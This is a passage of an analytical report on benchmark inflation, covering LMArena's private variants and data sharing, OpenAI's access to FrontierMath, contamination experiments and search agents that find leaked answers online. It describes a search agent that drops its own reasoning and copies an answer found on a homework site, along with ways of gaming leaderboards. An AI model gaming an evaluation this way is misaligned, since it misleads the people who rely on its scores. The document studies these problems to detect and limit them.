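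Private variants contribute to the imbalance because each one takes part in battles and collects prompts. When Cohere went from one variant to three for the study, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Another reason is that Arena picks some models more often than others. On the most extreme days in the sample, one Google model and one OpenAI model each appeared in 34% of battles, while no model from Reka or the Allen Institute exceeded 3.5% on any day.

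These maximum rates exaggerate the difference somewhat. The auditors saw only 100 to 200 battles on a typical day, and they took each provider's highest figure across all its models and days. A company with many models therefore had more chances of a high figure, which is the same best-of-*N* effect that the auditors criticise in the ratings. OpenAI's 34% also came from GPT-4.5 when it had just joined the site. An older version of LMArena's rules gave new models a sampling weight of 5 until they reached 3,000 votes, and gave the ten leading models a weight of 3. The organisers defended the higher weight for leading models by arguing that visitors have a better experience if they meet the best models more often, but it also sends more data to the companies that are already ahead.

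Once a model is retired, it yields no more data. Arena's public code listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues found 205 that had almost stopped appearing in battles. The 205 included 80% of proprietary models, 87.8% of open-weight models and 89% of open-source models. The difference between the groups is modest. LMArena accepted that it should mark retired models clearly.

Retiring models can also distort the ratings if visitors' interests change. Russian, for example, rose from 1% of prompts in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A retired model that was good at Russian would keep a rating based mostly on English. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through, while the mix of tasks was changing, also altered the order of the others.

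### Training on Arena data

Old prompts are useful because many of them recur. Singh and colleagues checked 197,217 conversations that Cohere received between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing duplicates eliminated an average of 20% of the prompts. Of the prompts from December, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, or 9% counting close paraphrases.

A company with the old prompts therefore has a small external store, in the sense used earlier. The company can practise on prompts that are likely to return and see which subjects and languages are becoming more common. The store does not contain an answer key, because a visitor still has to like the reply.

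To estimate how much such data helps, the researchers trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model for the same amount of training, but with different shares of Arena conversations. The rest of the training data came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks. Each copy then answered the 500 prompts in ArenaHard, a fixed set of difficult Arena prompts, and GPT-4o judged its answers against those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

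| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 26 points, which the paper reports as a 112% relative gain. With 500 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so chance cannot explain the rise. The experiment is good evidence that training on Arena conversations raises scores on ArenaHard. Because visitors repeat prompts, some training examples may also have closely resembled test prompts.

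LMArena replied that ArenaHard is not Arena, since it has a fixed set of questions and a language model as its judge. Singh and colleagues point to a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and the human ranking. That correlation measures how similarly the two tests rank existing models, and it does not guarantee that a model trained on Arena's data would gain as much with human voters as with GPT-4o, which may score some styles higher than people do. The experiment also compared models with a small Llama model, whereas the standard version of ArenaHard uses an old version of GPT-4, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto*. LMArena is right that nobody has shown a 112% gain on the live leaderboard.

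The effect on general ability is harder to judge. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, fell slightly, and Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that the gains are specific to Arena. But a model acquires most of its factual knowledge before this stage of training, so chat data would probably not raise its MMLU score even if the data made it a much better assistant. The Arena data also replaced other material, including mathematics, which could account for the small drop. To distinguish general improvement from gains specific to Arena, the researchers would need human ratings of the three models on conversations from outside Arena.

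Giving every model the same Arena data would make the comparison fairer, though it would also push them all towards what Arena's visitors like.

### Arena's rules in late 2026

The audit made five recommendations. Arena's rules as of October 2026, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, fully follow only one of them.

| Recommendation by Singh and colleagues | Arena's rules in October 2026 |
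|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant tested, with no retraction | Scores of unreleased models go only to the provider, which can withdraw a model during the test |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Providers may test several variants, with no stated limit except Arena's capacity |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | Arena reserves the right to retire models and does not set shares |
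| Choose the pairs whose next vote would reduce uncertainty most | Public models usually have equal chances, with adjustments for accuracy and visitors' experience |
| Disclose which models have gone | A public list records every model retired from battles |

LMArena rejected the first because it had always published results only for models the public can use. That is a sensible rule for a list of products, but it means readers can't tell whether a model is the best of two variants or the best of fifty. LMArena could solve this by publishing the number of variants behind each score, even if it kept their individual results private. Singh and colleagues asked providers to disclose that number as well.

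Some of the other rules are stricter than in 2025. Once Arena begins testing a public model, the provider cannot stop the test or suppress the score. A company that wants a score at launch based on early-access testing must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it, a rule that would have covered the Llama 4 case.

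Arena now marks a score as preliminary if the provider tested the model anonymously beforehand, regardless of the number of variants. The rule requires "enough" fresh votes but doesn't specify how many, or whether the earlier votes still count afterwards. Arena can leave them out. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in July 2026 Arena recalculated several scores for Claude Fable 5 using only votes from 1 July onwards.

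Arena's sampling rules require at least one public model in every battle and two in at least 20% of battles, so up to 80% can include an unreleased model. The April 2026 version of the rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, mentioned extra battles for new and leading models. The October version drops this example but still allows adjustments. In both versions, Arena states that it reweights votes to keep the scores unbiased whatever the sampling rates. Reweighting can correct the ratings, but it doesn't give the developer of a rarely sampled model more conversations to learn from.

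In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from battles that interrupt an ordinary chat with a model the visitor has chosen. In these battles, models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model used earlier in the chat. This new inequality would otherwise have helped the companies whose models people already used most, but Arena noticed it and added a term to the Bradley-Terry calculation to correct for it.

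### Paying for feedback

Arena still shares conversations with providers when it tests their unreleased models, to help them improve. It also sells feedback through a service called AI Evaluations, which offers detailed results, samples of the underlying data and guaranteed delivery times, according to LMArena's announcement. Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* dates the launch to September 2025 and reports that laboratories pay according to the number of battles, votes and prompts they use. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the service had annualized revenue of $100 million by June 2026.

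LMArena promised to evaluate all public models by the same method regardless of commercial interest, and to offer flexible prices to non-profit groups and developers of open models. Nothing in these sources suggests that it has broken the promise. But the promise does not cover how companies prepare their models. Even if Arena scores every final model fairly, a company that buys a million votes on its unreleased variants can choose among them more accurately than one that buys ten thousand.

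Arena has also made feedback faster. In 2026 it introduced AutoEval, which trains a model on millions of past votes to predict which answer visitors would prefer. For models released after the training data ended, Arena reports a correlation above 0.98 between AutoEval's rankings and those from live votes. AutoEval produces a ranking in less than an hour, and Arena suggests using it to shortlist the best models from a large pool before a live test.

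With such a tool, a company would no longer need thousands of human votes for each variant, so *N* could be in the hundreds. The real gain from choosing among more variants would carry over to the live score, but luck in the automatic stage wouldn't, because the live votes are new. AutoEval's accuracy also supports one of the audit's claims that LMArena had resisted, at least in part. Past votes contain a lot of information about what future visitors will like, so whoever holds more of them has an advantage.

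### Limiting feedback on a fixed test

Arena gets new prompts and voters every day, but many other leaderboards score every submission on the same hidden questions. Each score therefore gives a team some information about the answers, which it can exploit without reading the questions.

On a test with 1,000 yes-or-no questions, a team could submit 100 sheets of random answers and note the scores. Most would be close to 50%, some slightly above and some slightly below. The team then reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below 50%, so all the sheets are slightly better than chance. If it submits a final sheet with the most common answer to each question, that sheet will get about 60% right. With 1,000 random sheets, the final sheet would get about 79% right, but the team would still score about 50% on new questions.

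The simplest defence is to limit the number of submissions, since ten random sheets would raise the final score to only about 53%. NIST's plan for its 2026 text contest includes such a cap. But a cap stops honest teams from finding mistakes, and a team can get around it by registering under several names.

Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed an alternative in *The Ladder* (2015), which limits what each submission reveals. It works like this, if a higher score is better:

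1. The organisers choose a margin, say 5 percentage points, and set the team's posted score to the lowest possible value.
2. When the team submits a system, they score it on the hidden questions but do not reveal the result.
3. If the result beats the posted score by more than the margin, they round it to the nearest multiple of the margin and post it.
4. Otherwise they post the old score again.

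Suppose a team's posted score is 70%, and its next three systems score 74%, 62% and 77%. The team sees 70%, 70% and 75%, so it does not learn that the first of these systems was better than the second, or that the third scored above 75%.

The attack with random sheets now fails almost completely. Once the posted score is 50%, another random sheet has to score above 55% to change it, which happens about once in 1,400 attempts. When a sheet doesn't change the posted score, the team can't tell whether it scored above or below half, so it doesn't know which sheets to reverse.

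With a margin of 5 points, the posted score can rise at most about 20 times, however many systems the team submits, so all the feedback together reveals little about the hidden answers. Blum and Hardt proved that the error in the posted best score grows at most with the cube root of the logarithm of the number of submissions. On an ordinary leaderboard, an attack like the one above can make the error grow with the square root of the number of submissions.

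However, the leaderboard doesn't show real improvements smaller than the margin. A team that goes from 80% to 84% sees no change. Blum and Hardt also designed a version that sets the margin automatically, based on how much the new system's results differ from the previous best system's on each question. If the two systems are nearly identical, even a small gain in score counts as an improvement.

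Arena could borrow the idea by telling a provider a private variant's rating only if it beats the provider's previous best by, say, 20 points. This would make it harder to choose among close variants. But a provider that received the conversations could still have its own staff or another model judge the answers.

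## Advance access to the test questions

The Ladder and similar rules protect a hidden test only from competitors who don't already have it. A company that has the questions and answers can score every version of its model on its own computers, as often as it likes. OpenAI has had this kind of access to FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark it paid for.

### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

In November 2024, Epoch AI, a non-profit research organisation, announced FrontierMath, a benchmark that more than 60 mathematicians had helped to create. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024), in *FrontierMath*, explained that every problem had to be new and unpublished, with an answer that a program could check and that a guesser would have less than a 1% chance of getting right. None of the six models they tested solved more than 2% of the problems. The next month OpenAI announced a new model,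 o3, which it said had solved just over 25%. By January, Fortune (2025) described "a bit of a benchmarking scandal", because it had emerged that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

Epoch AI then wrote in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them, and has all the problem statements. OpenAI also has the solutions, except for 50 that Epoch was preparing to withhold. Epoch may test any company's models and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

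Those 300 problems make up Tiers 1–3, which run from undergraduate level to work for advanced graduate students. Epoch later added 50 research-level problems, called Tier 4, and made 12 of the 350 public. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* lists what OpenAI had of the rest:

| Problems | Number | OpenAI has the statements | OpenAI has the solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3, shared | 237 | Yes | Yes |
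| Tiers 1–3, held out | 53 | Yes | No |
| Tier 4, shared | 28 | Yes | Yes |
| Tier 4, held out | 20 | No | No |

Epoch's file names don't match this division. The set called "FrontierMath-2025-02-28-Private" contains all 290 problems in the first two rows, and a commenter on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* at first mistook it for the set withheld from OpenAI.

Epoch disclosed the arrangement in stages. Its contract required OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement. Epoch asked for permission before the November announcement and received it shortly before OpenAI announced o3. Epoch then acknowledged the partnership but did not mention that OpenAI owned the problems and had the solutions. The contract did allow Epoch to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying for their work, so the contract doesn't explain why many of them weren't told. In Epoch AI's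 *What is Epoch?* (2025), director Jaime Sevilla admitted that only contributors who explicitly asked had learned about OpenAI's funding. He also wrote that OpenAI's sole access had reduced confidence in its models' FrontierMath results.

### What the access proves

Epoch had only a verbal promise from OpenAI not to train on the problems. Nat McAleese of OpenAI made the broader public claim that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all. He added that hard, uncontaminated benchmarks are incredibly valuable, which suggests that OpenAI had a reason not to train on FrontierMath, since doing so would have spoiled a benchmark it had paid for. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed that o3's 25% score was genuine and that OpenAI had no incentive to lie. But he said Epoch couldn't vouch for the score until it had tested o3 itself.

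The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, thought Glazer was naive about incentives. A scientist caught lying loses a career, but a technology company may gain from a lie that works only briefly if it uses the time to build an unbeatable lead. Romer also called the 50-problem set an illusion, because OpenAI would have the problem statements and could hire mathematicians to solve them, perhaps even the people who wrote them.

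Romer showed that OpenAI had an opportunity, and possibly a motive, to train on the problems, but he offered no evidence that it had done so. He also wrongly predicted that OpenAI would not let Epoch assess o3 independently; Epoch published its own results in April 2025. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* reported that the model did worse than OpenAI had originally stated.

That lower score is not good evidence of cheating either. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used better supporting software or more computation, and notes that OpenAI tested o3 on an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. Any solutions o3 memorised during training should also have raised its score in Epoch's test, provided the released model was the one OpenAI had used.

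Nobody could have settled the matter in December 2024. OpenAI had run the test itself, and Epoch had not yet finished the held-out set.

### Uses that break no promise

A company that promises not to train on the answers can still use them in other ways. During training it saves many versions of a model, called checkpoints, and has to choose one. Suppose it scores ten equally good checkpoints on the 237 shared problems, and each is expected to solve half of them. If their errors were independent, luck alone would make the highest score about 5 points too high, by the same calculation as for Arena's private variants. Checkpoints of one model make many of the same mistakes, so the real figure would be smaller. As with Arena's variants, scoring the checkpoints also makes the company more likely to find any that really is better.

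Results on individual problems also show a company what its models can't do. If the models fail most of the algebraic geometry problems, the company can commission a thousand new ones in that field and train on those, without putting any FrontierMath problems in the training data.

A developer with advance access can also prepare for the style of the test. FrontierMath checks only the final answer, often a whole number, not a proof. Jay Pantone, a specialist in analytic combinatorics, wrote two Tier 4 problems that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solved. According to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, he accepted both solutions as valid but noted that they used numerical shortcuts he had not intended. A model trained to look for such shortcuts could do better on FrontierMath without getting better at proofs. Rivals can also study the format, using the 12 public problems and Epoch's published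 instructions, but OpenAI has hundreds of other problems to study.

McAleese's statement, if accurate, rules out all of this for o1 and o3. It doesn't cover later models.

### Putting test questions into training data on purpose

Researchers can measure the effect of training a model on a test by doing it deliberately. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes an experiment that fine-tuned (further trained) Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about 7 billion parameters, on three different sets of examples. One set included three full copies of six benchmarks.

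| Fine-tuning data | Average on six benchmarks | AIME 2025 | Minerva Math | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 clean examples | 42.5% | 21.7% | 34.0% | 77.5% |
| About 13,700 examples, including the tests | 53.3% | 40.0% | 44.5% | 77.5% |
| 1.2 million clean examples | 61.2% | 60.0% | 37.5% | 92.5% |

Contamination added 10.8 points on average. That is a large gain from a few thousand extra examples, given that using 80 times as much clean data added 18.7. But the contaminated model still got 60% of the questions wrong on AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, even though it had trained on all of them. On AMC 2023, another competition, it gained nothing. An unremarkable score with many wrong answers therefore doesn't rule out contamination.

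Contamination can also occur much earlier, in the pretraining that gives a model its general command of language. For *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), researchers pretrained small models on text that contained copies of the test questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems. Scores rose with model size and with the number of copies. Ten copies or fewer made little difference, but models trained on about 100 reached the maximum score. The researchers then gave these models two altered versions of the test and concluded that they had memorised the answers rather than become better at mathematics.

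Later training can remove some of the advantage a model gains from seeing test questions. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), researchers inserted the correct answers to questions from seven benchmarks into the pretraining data, and accuracy rose with the number of repetitions. They inserted one group of questions only early in the run, and the model lost much of the gain from these as training continued. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* reports that larger models lost the advantage more readily when training ran longer than usual, although it compared only models of 34 million to 93 million parameters.

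The effect of seeing the answers therefore depends on when the model sees them as well as how often. A few copies early in pretraining may have little effect, whereas answers used in the last stage of training aren't followed by further training that could weaken their effect. The exact numbers of copies can't be applied to OpenAI's models, which are much larger and may memorise a text after fewer repetitions.

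### Comparing seen and unseen questions

Outsiders can't inspect a company's training data, but they can compare its model's accuracy on the questions the company had answers to with its accuracy on the held-out questions. A model that memorised answers should do better on the first set.

Epoch AI has published such comparisons for three OpenAI models. The earliest, in *FrontierMath Tier 4*, counts every problem that GPT-5 Pro solved in at least one of two runs.

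| Model | Problems | Solved, of those shared with OpenAI | Solved, of those held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 123 of 237 (52%) | 22 of 53 (42%) |

(Epoch gives percentages for GPT-5.4 Pro, and the counts here are the whole numbers that match them.)

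In the last row, GPT-5.4 Pro did 10 points better on the shared problems, as it would if it had memorised some answers. The standard error of a difference between two proportions is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.52\times 0.48}{237}+\frac{0.42\times 0.58}{53}} \approx 0.075$$

The 95% confidence interval is 1.96 standard errors, or about 15 points, either way, which gives a range of −4 to +25 points. Epoch AI correctly reports that the difference is not statistically significant. But the result is compatible both with no memorisation and with memorisation that accounts for nearly half of the model's score on the shared problems. If the whole 10-point gap came from memorised answers, the model's overall score without them would be about 42% instead of 50%.

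About four fifths of the variance in this comparison comes from the 53 held-out problems, so adding more shared ones would hardly help. For a model that solves around half of the problems, the comparison has an 80% chance of detecting memorisation only if memorisation raises the model's score by about 21 points. The comparison would detect a gain of 10.8 points, the average in the Qwen experiment, less than a third of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gain, Epoch would need nearly 400 problems in each set, but FrontierMath had only 350 in total.

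On Tier 4, all three models scored 14 to 32 points higher on the held-out problems than on the shared ones, and Epoch AI saw no evidence of over-fitting in GPT-5.2 Pro's result. But the 20 held-out problems are probably easier for language models, in which case the comparison could hide a good deal of memorisation. Memorising correct answers shouldn't make a model worse at those questions, and if the two sets were equally hard, a split as uneven as GPT-5.2 Pro's would occur only about 3% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. For example, if the held-out problems were easier by 40 points and memorised answers added 10 points on the shared problems, GPT-5.4 Pro would score 30 points lower on the shared set, as it does in the table.

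The sets in Tiers 1–3 may also differ in difficulty. Epoch withheld solutions at random, but its conflict-of-interest statement suggests that it drew them from the last batch of problems it added, which may have been harder or easier than the earlier ones.

Models from companies without access can show how hard each set is. If *A* is the accuracy of the model under suspicion and *B* that of a rival, an estimate of the inflation is

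$$(A_{\text{shared}} - A_{\text{held out}}) - (B_{\text{shared}} - B_{\text{held out}})$$

Suppose a rival model solved 45% of the 237 shared problems and 41% of the 53 held-out ones. The held-out set would seem 4 points harder, leaving 6 points of GPT-5.4 Pro's 10-point gap unexplained. If the two models got different results on 30% of the problems, the interval around that 6-point estimate would extend about 16 points either way, so this method removes a bias but doesn't make the estimate much more precise. Averaging over several rivals would help a little. Epoch's posts give the split only for OpenAI's models, but Epoch also tests other companies' models and could publish the split for those too.

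Even a much larger held-out set wouldn't reveal indirect uses of access. If a company commissioned new geometry problems after seeing its model's failures, the model would improve on both the shared and held-out geometry questions, so no gap would appear between the two scores. To detect this advantage, an evaluator must check whether the company's lead over rivals shrinks on a separate test of similar difficulty that the company had no involvement in.

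### The June 2026 correction

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch released a corrected version on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. The benchmark now has 295 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 43 in Tier 4.

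Epoch AI had expected far fewer errors. In 2024, a second review of a random sample found errors in about one in 20 problems. Later, Epoch's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* put known, uncorrected errors at 2% and used 10% as a cautious estimate.

All the comparisons in the table above predate the correction. When the official answer is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly loses the point, while a model that has memorised the official answer gets it. The errors therefore lowered the scores of models that had not memorised the answers, and may have done so by different amounts in the two sets.

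Wrong answers in the key also provide a much better test for memorisation. FrontierMath answers are hard to guess, so a model that worked through a problem would rarely arrive at the same wrong number as the key by chance. If OpenAI's models had given the official wrong answers to several shared problems and rivals' models hadn't, that would be stronger evidence than any 10-point gap. The comparison with rivals is necessary because a model can also make the same mistake as the problem's author. Epoch could run this check on its old records with only a handful of wrong answers in the key.

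OpenAI still has exclusive access to a subset of the corrected benchmark. On Tier 4, comparing seen and unseen problems will soon be pointless for the best models, because a model that solves every problem scores the same on both. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2*, a page that lists this model's results beside the records, gives the best score on the corrected Tier 4 as 100%. A model this capable also strengthens Romer's objection to the held-out set in Tiers 1–3, because a company with the problem statements may no longer need to hire mathematicians to get the solutions.

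### Questions that reach a company through testing

Even without a special agreement, a company that runs a model on its own servers receives every question that evaluators send the model, as happens on Arena. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 255 papers and estimated that researchers had exposed ChatGPT and GPT-4 to about 4.7 million test items from 263 benchmarks within a year.

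Much of that exposure came through ChatGPT's website, where OpenAI could use conversations for training. Since March 2023, OpenAI by default has not trained on data that customers send through its API, and other providers offer businesses similar terms. Evaluators who use such an API now have some contractual protection, but they still can't see what happens to their questions.

When Epoch wanted to test GPT-5 Pro, Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and xAI's Grok 4 Heavy on Tier 4, none of the three had a programming interface, so its staff entered the 48 problems by hand in the companies' web apps, according to Epoch AI. They used the ChatGPT website again for GPT-5.2 Pro after technical trouble with the interface. OpenAI's servers had therefore already processed the 20 problems held out from OpenAI before Epoch tested GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro on them. Google's and xAI's servers had processed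 all 48, including the 28 that only OpenAI was supposed to have. There is no sign that any of the companies saved or studied the problems.

A company could easily find the problems in its logs. Epoch publishes the instructions that accompany each problem in its automated tests, so a search for their opening sentence would bring up the whole set. The logs don't contain Epoch's solutions, but they do contain the model's attempts, some of them correct. The company could also run a stronger model several times on each problem and treat the answers that its attempts agree on as probably right.

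If anyone can download a model, evaluators can test it without using the developer's servers. Epoch AI tested DeepSeek-V3.2 through Fireworks, another hosting company, "for data security". The switch did not appear to put the model at a disadvantage, since it did equally well with either host on public benchmarks. But Fireworks returned so many errors that Epoch used only a random sample of 100 problems from Tiers 1–3, which made the score less precise. Evaluators can do the same with a closed model only if the developer agrees to run it where the developer can't see the questions.

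### Problems that nobody has solved

In 2025 Epoch AI promised to keep ownership of its future benchmarks and to offer AI companies equal access. Some of its newer tests avoid leaked solutions by using questions with no known answer. Epoch's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were unsolved as of August 2026. AI systems must prove or disprove each statement within a fixed budget. For a separate collection of open problems, Epoch offers companies paid access to the programs that check solutions, and commits on its *FrontierMath* page to grant this access uniformly and never exclusively.

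When the test began, no answer key existed, and every company could read the Erdős problems. But a company can privately spend far more than the test's budget on the problems, keep the proofs it finds, and train its next model on those proofs. That model could then reproduce a proof within the budget and appear to have discovered it during the test.

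## Searching the web during the test

Many language models can now search the web while they answer, so they can find test questions and answers that they never saw in training. Researchers call this search-time contamination. It requires no arrangement with the owner of the test, because a single public copy is enough. It also varies between runs, depending on which pages the model could open and which it found. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, conclude that a benchmark's designers can't certify in advance that it is free of the problem. Whoever runs the test has to check for it and report the result with the score.

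### How a search agent comes across the answers

A search agent works in a loop. It identifies what information it needs and sends a query to a search engine, which returns a list of web addresses with short extracts. It then opens some of the pages, records what is relevant, and either searches again or answers.

Test questions are often long and specific, so a search that repeats part of one can return the question itself. Copies appear on Hugging Face, where researchers share datasets and models, and on exam-preparation sites, flashcard sites and forums. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows an agent working through a medical question until it opens a page on Chegg, a homework-help site, that contains the answer. The agent then drops its own reasoning and adopts the answer it found.

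Wang and colleagues distinguish three levels of leakage:

| Level | What the agent finds | How the researchers detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark metadata | A web address that points to a dataset or question bank | They compare each address with a list of patterns |
| Question context | The wording of the question, or the passage it came from, without the answer | They measure the longest stretch of text that the page and the question share |
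| Explicit answer | The question together with its correct answer | A language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, reads the page and decides |

The answer detector seems fairly reliable. It flagged 39 steps in the agent's runs on one benchmark, MedQA, and human reviewers agreed with about 95% of those flags. On part of a second benchmark, Medbullets, all its flags were correct and it caught 83% of the cases that people had identified. The 83% is based on at most about a dozen cases, because the detector flagged only ten steps in the whole benchmark.

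Wang and colleagues report no such check for the address detector, which uses very broad patterns. These include all of GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and the words "test" and "question", so a page about blood tests could count as benchmark metadata. The detector flagged 74% of the questions in one benchmark, and most of those flags did not lead to an answer.

### Results on six medical benchmarks

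The researchers ran their main experiment on Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent from Alibaba, where some of them work. They chose it because it shows every query, page and reasoning step. They tested it with and without web search on medical exam questions and on the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of very hard questions written by experts.

| Benchmark | Questions | Agent found the answer online | Correct without search | Correct with search | Correct where it found the answer |
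|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 507 (24.3%) | 72.5% | 87.3% | 95% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 42 (7.7%) | 92.0% | 94.9% | 98% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 9 (3.0%) | 73.2% | 76.2% | 89% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 34 (2.7%) | 89.0% | 91.3% | 97% |
| HLE, biology and chemistry | 149 | 3 (2.0%) | 15.4% | 24.8% | 100% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 23 (0.9%) | 28.4% | 40.6% | 74% |

(The last column combines two groups that Wang and colleagues report separately.)

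MedMCQA, a 2022 benchmark drawn from Indian medical entrance exams, leaked the most. Exam-preparation sites have copied its questions widely. The agent also found answers to a few questions from each of two newer benchmarks, MedXpertQA and the HLE subset, which both date from 2025.

Wang and colleagues write that the agent exceeded 95% accuracy after finding an answer, however difficult the benchmark. Their figures support this for only three of the six benchmarks, though MedMCQA was just below 95%. On MedXpertQA, the agent still got 6 of 23 questions wrong. One reason may be that websites sometimes list the answer options in a different order, which can mislead the agent for a turn or two.

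On the two hardest benchmarks, search raised the score by much more than leaked answers could explain. On MedXpertQA it added 12 points. The agent answered 17 questions correctly after finding the answer, so even if it would otherwise have missed all 17, leaks account for at most 0.7 of those points. On HLE, they account for at most 2 of the 9 points search added. The rest presumably comes mostly from legitimate research, such as reading a clinical guideline or a paper, although the detector may have missed some leaks. In the lookup formula given earlier, a search engine affected only *q*, the share of test items found, but for a search agent it also raises *a*, the accuracy on everything else. On the other four benchmarks, the upper limit calculated the same way is close to or above the whole gain from search, so leaks could explain most or all of it.

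Finding the answer online does little to raise the score of a system that already knows it. The researchers gave the first 100 MedQA questions to Gemini Deep Research, a commercial agent that shows which pages it visited but not its full search. For 60 of the questions, it opened a page containing both the question and the answer. Its accuracy was 99% with search and 97% without, so the leaks can have raised its score only slightly. But an evaluator who saw only the 99% could not rule out that the agent had copied most of its answers.

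Two other commercial agents leaked less on the same questions. Step Deep Research opened an answer page for 9 and Valyu for none. Valyu appears to search selected sources, such as the medical research database PubMed, instead of the general web. Such a restriction protects a test only if it excludes the source of the questions. The researchers therefore also tested Valyu on PubMedQA, a benchmark built from PubMed articles, and found leaks for most of the questions (the paper gives the rate as 78% in one place and 65 out of 100 in another).

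### Are leaked questions as hard as the others?

The paper's main result is that contamination can inflate scores by up to 4%. This figure appears to come from HLE, where the agent got 24.8% right overall but 20.8% on questions where no suspicious web address came up. However, the agent found the actual answer online for only three HLE questions, and without those three its score would be 23.3%, or 1.5 points lower.

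Comparisons like these assume that leaked and clean questions are equally hard, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The most direct test would be to compare the agent's accuracy on the two groups with search turned off. They ran the agent without search on all the questions but report only its overall accuracy.

Their other figures allow a partial test. The table below leaves out every question for which the agent found the question text or the answer. If a suspicious address were unrelated to difficulty, the two columns should be about the same.

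| Benchmark | Correct when no suspicious address appeared | Correct when one appeared but led to neither question nor answer |
|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 90.2% | 84.4% |
| MedQA | 92.8% | 88.0% |
| MedXpertQA | 37.6% | 44.3% |

The differences are between 2.4 and 3.3 standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. On MedMCQA and MedQA, the suspicious addresses tended to appear with harder questions, perhaps because an agent that is stuck searches for longer and sees more pages. On MedXpertQA, they tended to appear with easier questions. The assumption of equal difficulty therefore looks unsafe, and assuming that leaked questions are always harder would not correct for it.

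This matters most for MedMCQA. If the leaked questions were as hard as the rest, leaks added about 2.5 points to the agent's score. But the agent did much worse on the 115 questions for which it found a copy without the answer, getting only 62% right. If the questions with leaked answers were that hard, leaks added about 8 points, more than half the gain from search. This second estimate may be too high, because an agent that solves a question quickly stops before it finds any copy. The true inflation could be well above or below 4%, depending on the benchmark.

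### Blocking the source and asking again

A better method is to block the pages that leaked questions and run those questions again. This compares each question with itself, so differences in difficulty no longer affect the result.

*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) was the first study to measure the problem. It tested three search agents from Perplexity, an AI search company, on HLE and two other benchmarks. For HLE, the detector simply flagged any web address that contained both "huggingface" and "hle".

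It flagged about 3.4% of HLE questions, 1% of SimpleQA (short factual questions), and 2% to 4% of GPQA (graduate-level science questions). After the researchers blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the flagged questions fell by about 15%. Because so few questions were affected, this lowers the overall HLE score by only about half a point, but that is enough to change the order of models that are nearly tied.

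The rerun on GPQA revealed an effect of the leaks that comparing flagged questions with the others had missed. The agents had done no better on the flagged questions, but when the researchers blocked Hugging Face, the accuracy of one agent, Sonar Deep Research, fell on them. The leaks had helped it with questions that it would otherwise have found harder than average.

Han and colleagues also tested agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page. The researchers suspected that those companies' search tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews. Rival agents can therefore have unequal access to the answers because they use different search tools.

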